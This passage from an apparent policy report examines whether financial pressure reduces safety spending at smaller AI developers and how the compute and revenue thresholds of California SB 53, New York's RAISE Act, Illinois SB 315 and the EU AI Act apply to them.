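Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, shows how rules can also hurt small companies through their customers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used before and after enforcement began in May 2018. Within a week, the websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors had fallen 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which made the market 17 percent more concentrated and increased the shares of Google and Facebook. Most of this change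 had faded by the end of the year, except in advertising, so it may have been mostly a cautious first reaction. Similar caution among buyers of AI could leave a smaller developer with less revenue to pay for safety, even if it could afford to comply with every rule.

### How far the results apply to AI developers

Even if money affected safety at AI developers as much as it did in other industries, the effect would be modest. In Cohn and Wardlaw's study, extra cash worth 14.6 percent of a company's assets cut injuries by roughly a tenth. The differences between AI developers are much larger. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, all four large developers reported tests for dangerous capabilities and none of the three smaller ones did. However, injuries measure the results of safety work, and safety spending may have changed by far more than injuries did.

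Smaller AI developers get most of their money from investors, while most of these studies concern debt or profits. Shares carry no interest and no repayment date, so a developer that has just sold shares is under less pressure than a company that has borrowed the same amount. But a developer with heavy losses has no profits to use if investors stop funding it. The squeeze on safety spending should therefore be weak just after a funding round and grow stronger as the money runs out. Madsen's study of airlines suggests that managers may also rush out a model to meet a target before a new round, even if they still have enough cash to test it properly.

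A developer that can cut its computing spending may face less pressure to cut safety. An airline needs fuel and a crew for every flight, whereas a developer that rents chips by the month can run fewer experiments and keep its safety team. A contract lasting several years removes that option and works much like a debt, because the payments fall due whether or not sales have grown. During the financial crisis, injuries and recalls rose at companies with large payments falling due. Developers with long contracts and disappointing sales would be in a similar position.

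The people harmed by AI are mostly outsiders, which reduces a developer's reason to spend on safety. Employers, by contrast, pay for their workers' injuries through lost work, insurance and higher wages for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw put the cost to the company at roughly $99,000 per injury, though they warn that this figure rests on many assumptions. Even so, *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, which covers more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years, found that those with safe workplaces were less likely to survive. The researchers judged safety by claims for disabling injuries, according to Safety+Health's *Researchers study link between worker safety, business longevity*, and busy, growing businesses may have more of these claims, which could help explain the result. If employers can gain from neglecting their own staff's safety, AI developers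 have even less reason to protect outsiders. That would lower safety spending but also make it less sensitive to computing costs, because a shortage of money can hold back only work that managers want to do.

Government inspectors hold airlines and workplaces to a minimum level of safety. Rose suggests that close supervision may be one reason the safety of the largest airlines varied little with their profits. Smaller AI developers face few outside checks on their testing, so they have more room to cut it when money is short. This would strengthen any effect of computing costs on their safety spending.

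Nobody can yet repeat these studies for AI, because too few accidents are on record. Rose's study covered about 980 airline accidents, and its main estimate still fell just short of statistical significance. If a researcher compared two equally busy groups of AI developers, one with plenty of cash and one without, and their accident rates differed by 7.4 percent, as in Rose's study, each group would need about 1,300 accidents for the difference to be statistically significant. Managers and investors also have too few accidents to judge by. A developer can cut its testing for years without any visible rise in accidents, which makes safety easy to cut when money runs short.

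## What companies and lawmakers say about the burden

A legal duty to test would make it harder for a developer to cut testing when money runs short. Three American states and the European Union now have laws on the most advanced models, but the state laws exempt most smaller developers from the main duties. Most people who argue about these exemptions have money at stake, so their statements are better evidence of what they want than of what safety work costs.

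### The investors' case for a revenue threshold

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and was an early backer of Mistral, argues that safety duties burden small companies. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), written for the firm, says that complying would come at the expense of startups' product and business development. It doesn't estimate how much compliance would cost.

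Lawmakers can spare small companies by setting a threshold, but people disagree about what it should measure. Appenzeller and Perault reject training cost as the measure because several companies may contribute to one model. DeepSeek, for example, made one model by training Meta's open-weight Llama further on reasoning examples from its own models. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that this further training cost less than $1,000 and that the research behind it cost millions. Counting all the related research at both companies would bring the total close to $1 billion.

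They also estimate that up to 90 percent of a model's cost comes before the final training run, which roughly agrees with Denain and Wu's figures. A startup with a $20 million final run might therefore exceed a $100 million threshold if the law counted its research spending. They object to compute thresholds because computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed number of calculations covers more companies every year.

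Appenzeller and Perault prefer revenue as a measure because a company with large sales can pay lawyers and accountants, but they add that even substantial revenue can overstate what a company can afford, because training is so expensive. They come close to saying that computing costs squeeze safety spending, but they don't name a startup that has cut its testing. If a startup had to take money from its product to comply, its managers would presumably spend that money on the product if they had no duty to comply, which suggests a choice of priorities as well as a shortage of money.

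A revenue threshold can also exempt large companies. Appenzeller and Perault say that a $100 billion threshold proposed in Texas would probably still separate startups from larger companies. But it would have exempted both OpenAI, which had revenue of $13 billion in 2025, and Anthropic, which had less than $5 billion.

### Why a small company's model can still be dangerous

The harm people could do with a model doesn't depend on how much revenue it earns. A developer that gives away an open-weight model may earn almost nothing from it, but attackers could still use it. In Moonshot's tests, open models from Moonshot and DeepSeek solved more than 80 percent of the hacking tasks.

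California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest models. He objected that it ignored smaller, specialised models that could be just as dangerous. Andreessen Horowitz had also campaigned against the bill, but because it thought the bill covered too much and burdened developers.

The law that followed, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, acknowledges both concerns. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that trail the leaders, but it also found that their models might pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future and might then require another law.

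Training compute is a better guide than revenue to a model's abilities, but it becomes less reliable over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. A fixed compute threshold will therefore cover more companies, as the investors fear, while missing more of the models capable enough to worry about.

### Where the laws draw the line

The laws measure training compute in operations, which are single calculations. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the European one of 10²⁵.

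| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Assess the model before release, be able to shut it down, hire an outside auditor every year | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
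| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue | Test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 |

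Under SB 53, a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has only light duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. These duties don't require the company to do any testing. The law counts the combined revenue of companies under common control, so a small developer with a high-revenue parent company can still have the full duties.

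The first version of New York's law covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train their most advanced models, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that an amendment replaced this threshold with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. A startup that spends $200 million on such training and has $100 million in sales would have had the full duties under the first version but now has only the light ones, as Andreessen Horowitz would want. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires incident reports within 72 hours, much sooner than California does.

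Illinois is the only one of the three states to require yearly independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The audits start in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids fees that depend on the result. If the audit costs as much as the cheapest kind that Brundage and colleagues priced, it would take about 0.1 percent of revenue at a company whose revenue has just passed $500 million. The maximum penalty for skipping an audit the first time is $1 million, not much more than the audit might cost.

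The European Union's rules have no revenue threshold, so a startup with a sufficiently large model has to test it. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code lets small and mid-sized companies comply in simpler ways and ask the EU's AI Office for support. This can reduce their paperwork, but they still have to assess and reduce the risks. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is a much larger share of revenue for a small company.

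### What the thresholds mean for smaller developers

DeepSeek's published figures allow a rough estimate of what it costs to reach these thresholds. Training its V3 model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and cost $5.6 million at the rental price the company assumed. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $17 million and 10²⁶ about $170 million, though newer chips should lower both costs. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for a whole year of models cost $32 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai. Either company is therefore unlikely to have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2025. In that case, neither had even the light duties under SB 53, though one of their models could have crossed the European threshold.

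Mistral is probably also between the two thresholds. It trained Mistral Large 4 on 3,800 chips. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible speed for recent chips, the cluster would take about one month to reach 10²⁵ operations and about ten months to reach 10²⁶.

Low safety spending at these companies may therefore reflect the lack of a legal duty, at least in the United States. The exemptions can't fully explain the gap between large and small developers, because according to SB 53 the major companies had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. But the exemptions let a smaller developer with other priorities skip this work without breaking US state law.

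Mistral's record in Europe is harder to interpret. It signed the Code of Practice in 2025, but in mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published tests of its models for dangerous capabilities. Mistral may have done tests and reported them only to the AI Office, or it may have waited until August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Two months later, Mistral held back the weights of Large 4 while outsiders tested the model. It had also just raised €3 billion, so either the law or the money could explain the change.

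### Official estimates of the cost

The European Commission estimated compliance costs when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. For an AI system worth €170,000 in a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, it put the cost at €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 percent. Checking that the system met the rules would add €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission estimated the hours each task would take and multiplied them by a typical wage.

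These figures don't apply to companies that develop large general-purpose models, because the European Parliament and member governments added the duties for such models during negotiations, after the 2021 proposal. A calculation based on working hours would also leave out much of what makes tests expensive, such as compute, specialist materials and release delays.

New York and Illinois will charge each large developer a proportional share of the cost of running their laws. Neither the New York act nor the Illinois senate's text gives an amount. Smaller developers don't pay this charge, so it can't explain low safety spending among them.

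### How a threshold could separate duty from money

Suppose two developers have each trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and one has revenue of $490 million and the other $510 million. They can afford similar safety work and pay similar prices for chips, but only the second has the full legal duties. If safety spending jumps at $500 million in revenue, the law is the likely cause. If spending rises smoothly with revenue, the duties are making little difference, and money or something else that grows with the company matters more. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

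A jump would also be evidence against a squeeze, because it would suggest that companies just below the threshold could have afforded more safety work but chose not to. The absence of a jump would be harder to interpret, because companies on both sides might be spending too little or already doing more than the law requires.

To detect whether the duty changes safety's share of costs, researchers would need many more companies than exist near the threshold. If that share typically varies by two percentage points between similar companies and the duty raises it by one point, a study would need about 63 companies on each side of the threshold for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, with about 30 projected by 2027 and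 more than 200 by 2030. Several of those models will come from the same few companies, and the largest developers already earn far more than $500 million.

Developers could also plan around the thresholds. One might stop training just short of 10²⁶ operations, though few would turn away customers to keep revenue below $500 million. Others might start preparing a year early, which would hide part of the effect.

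The spending test can't be done with public data because developers don't publish their safety spending. Comparing what they report would be easier, since safety frameworks and test results are often public. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish their results, so reporting could jump at the threshold even if those developers had been running the same tests privately for years. The Illinois audits will provide more information about how companies work, but they cover only companies above the threshold, so they can't be used to compare those companies with smaller ones.

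Europe's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations may be better to study, because more models are near it and the duties it triggers include testing. Researchers could compare the published tests of models just above and just below it. They would have to rely on outside estimates of training compute for many models, and a twofold error could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

California may eventually provide two more tests. From January 2027, a state department must review SB 53's definitions every year, and if the threshold changes, researchers could compare the same companies before and after. The law also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. If California builds it and gives some small developers cheap access, researchers could test the squeeze more directly than through a change in legal duties, by checking whether those companies put any of the savings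 into safety.

### Whom regulation would protect

Large developers have asked for more regulation, and critics suspect them of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to serve their own interests. The argument intensified in October 2026, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft. Independent evaluators would examine developers and their models, and developers could pay the evaluators. The government could block only models that posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

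David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, objected to the draft bill's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, warning that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The draft also has a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). If the bill covered only companies that passed both thresholds, most startups would be exempt whatever the compute threshold was. If passing the compute threshold were enough, Sacks's concern would be reasonable, since 10²⁵ operations may now cost less than $20 million.

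Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the bill would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, and that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). If Hashim is right, the danger of regulatory capture is that the largest companies get weak rules that suit them, which can happen without any extra cost to small competitors.

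On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to control the overall pace of development. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

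Commercial motives are easy to find. Mills (2026) points out in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that large developers have to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run. Audits and embedded evaluators are mostly fixed costs, so they would hurt a small competitor more than a large developer if the law covered both. The waiting period would instead mainly slow the companies that are furthest ahead, which could give others time to catch up.

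The state laws are also evidence against the simplest charge, that large AI companies want regulation to crush startups. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News, even though its audits apply to them and exempt most of their smaller rivals. A company that wanted to crush startups would have had little reason to support such a bill. The two companies may still have gained from it, since it also binds their large competitors and they already did much of what it requires.

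Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability to discipline developers instead of a system of government approval. This would probably change the behaviour of small companies least because, as Shavell's work explains, the threat of a lawsuit has less effect on a company that couldn't pay for the damage. Sacks also has interests of his own as an investor.

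Smaller developers complain more about the rules and the motives behind them than about the price of safety work. In July 2025, Mistral joined Airbus, ASML and dozens of other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act because they found the rules unclear and overlapping. Mistral's chief executive later dismissed the American safety debate as a cover for competitors' negligence. Moonshot defends open weights by arguing that they help people protect old software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is also a powerful ally of open models and has been on the opposite side from Amodei all year, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every size, so it gains when there are more developers.

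Some startup founders say that price affects how much security work they do. In *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) spoke to the co-founder of Town, which makes an AI assistant. He said that constant security monitoring used to be too expensive to be worthwhile, but AI tools had changed that. The co-founder of Modal, which provides computing infrastructure, said his company now uses AI models in place of some of its expensive outside consultants. These remarks are informal, come from companies that aren't known for training large models, and concern the price of security work, not compute. Security also protects a company's own business, so its managers have more reason to buy cheaper security than to buy a test for biological weapons knowledge.
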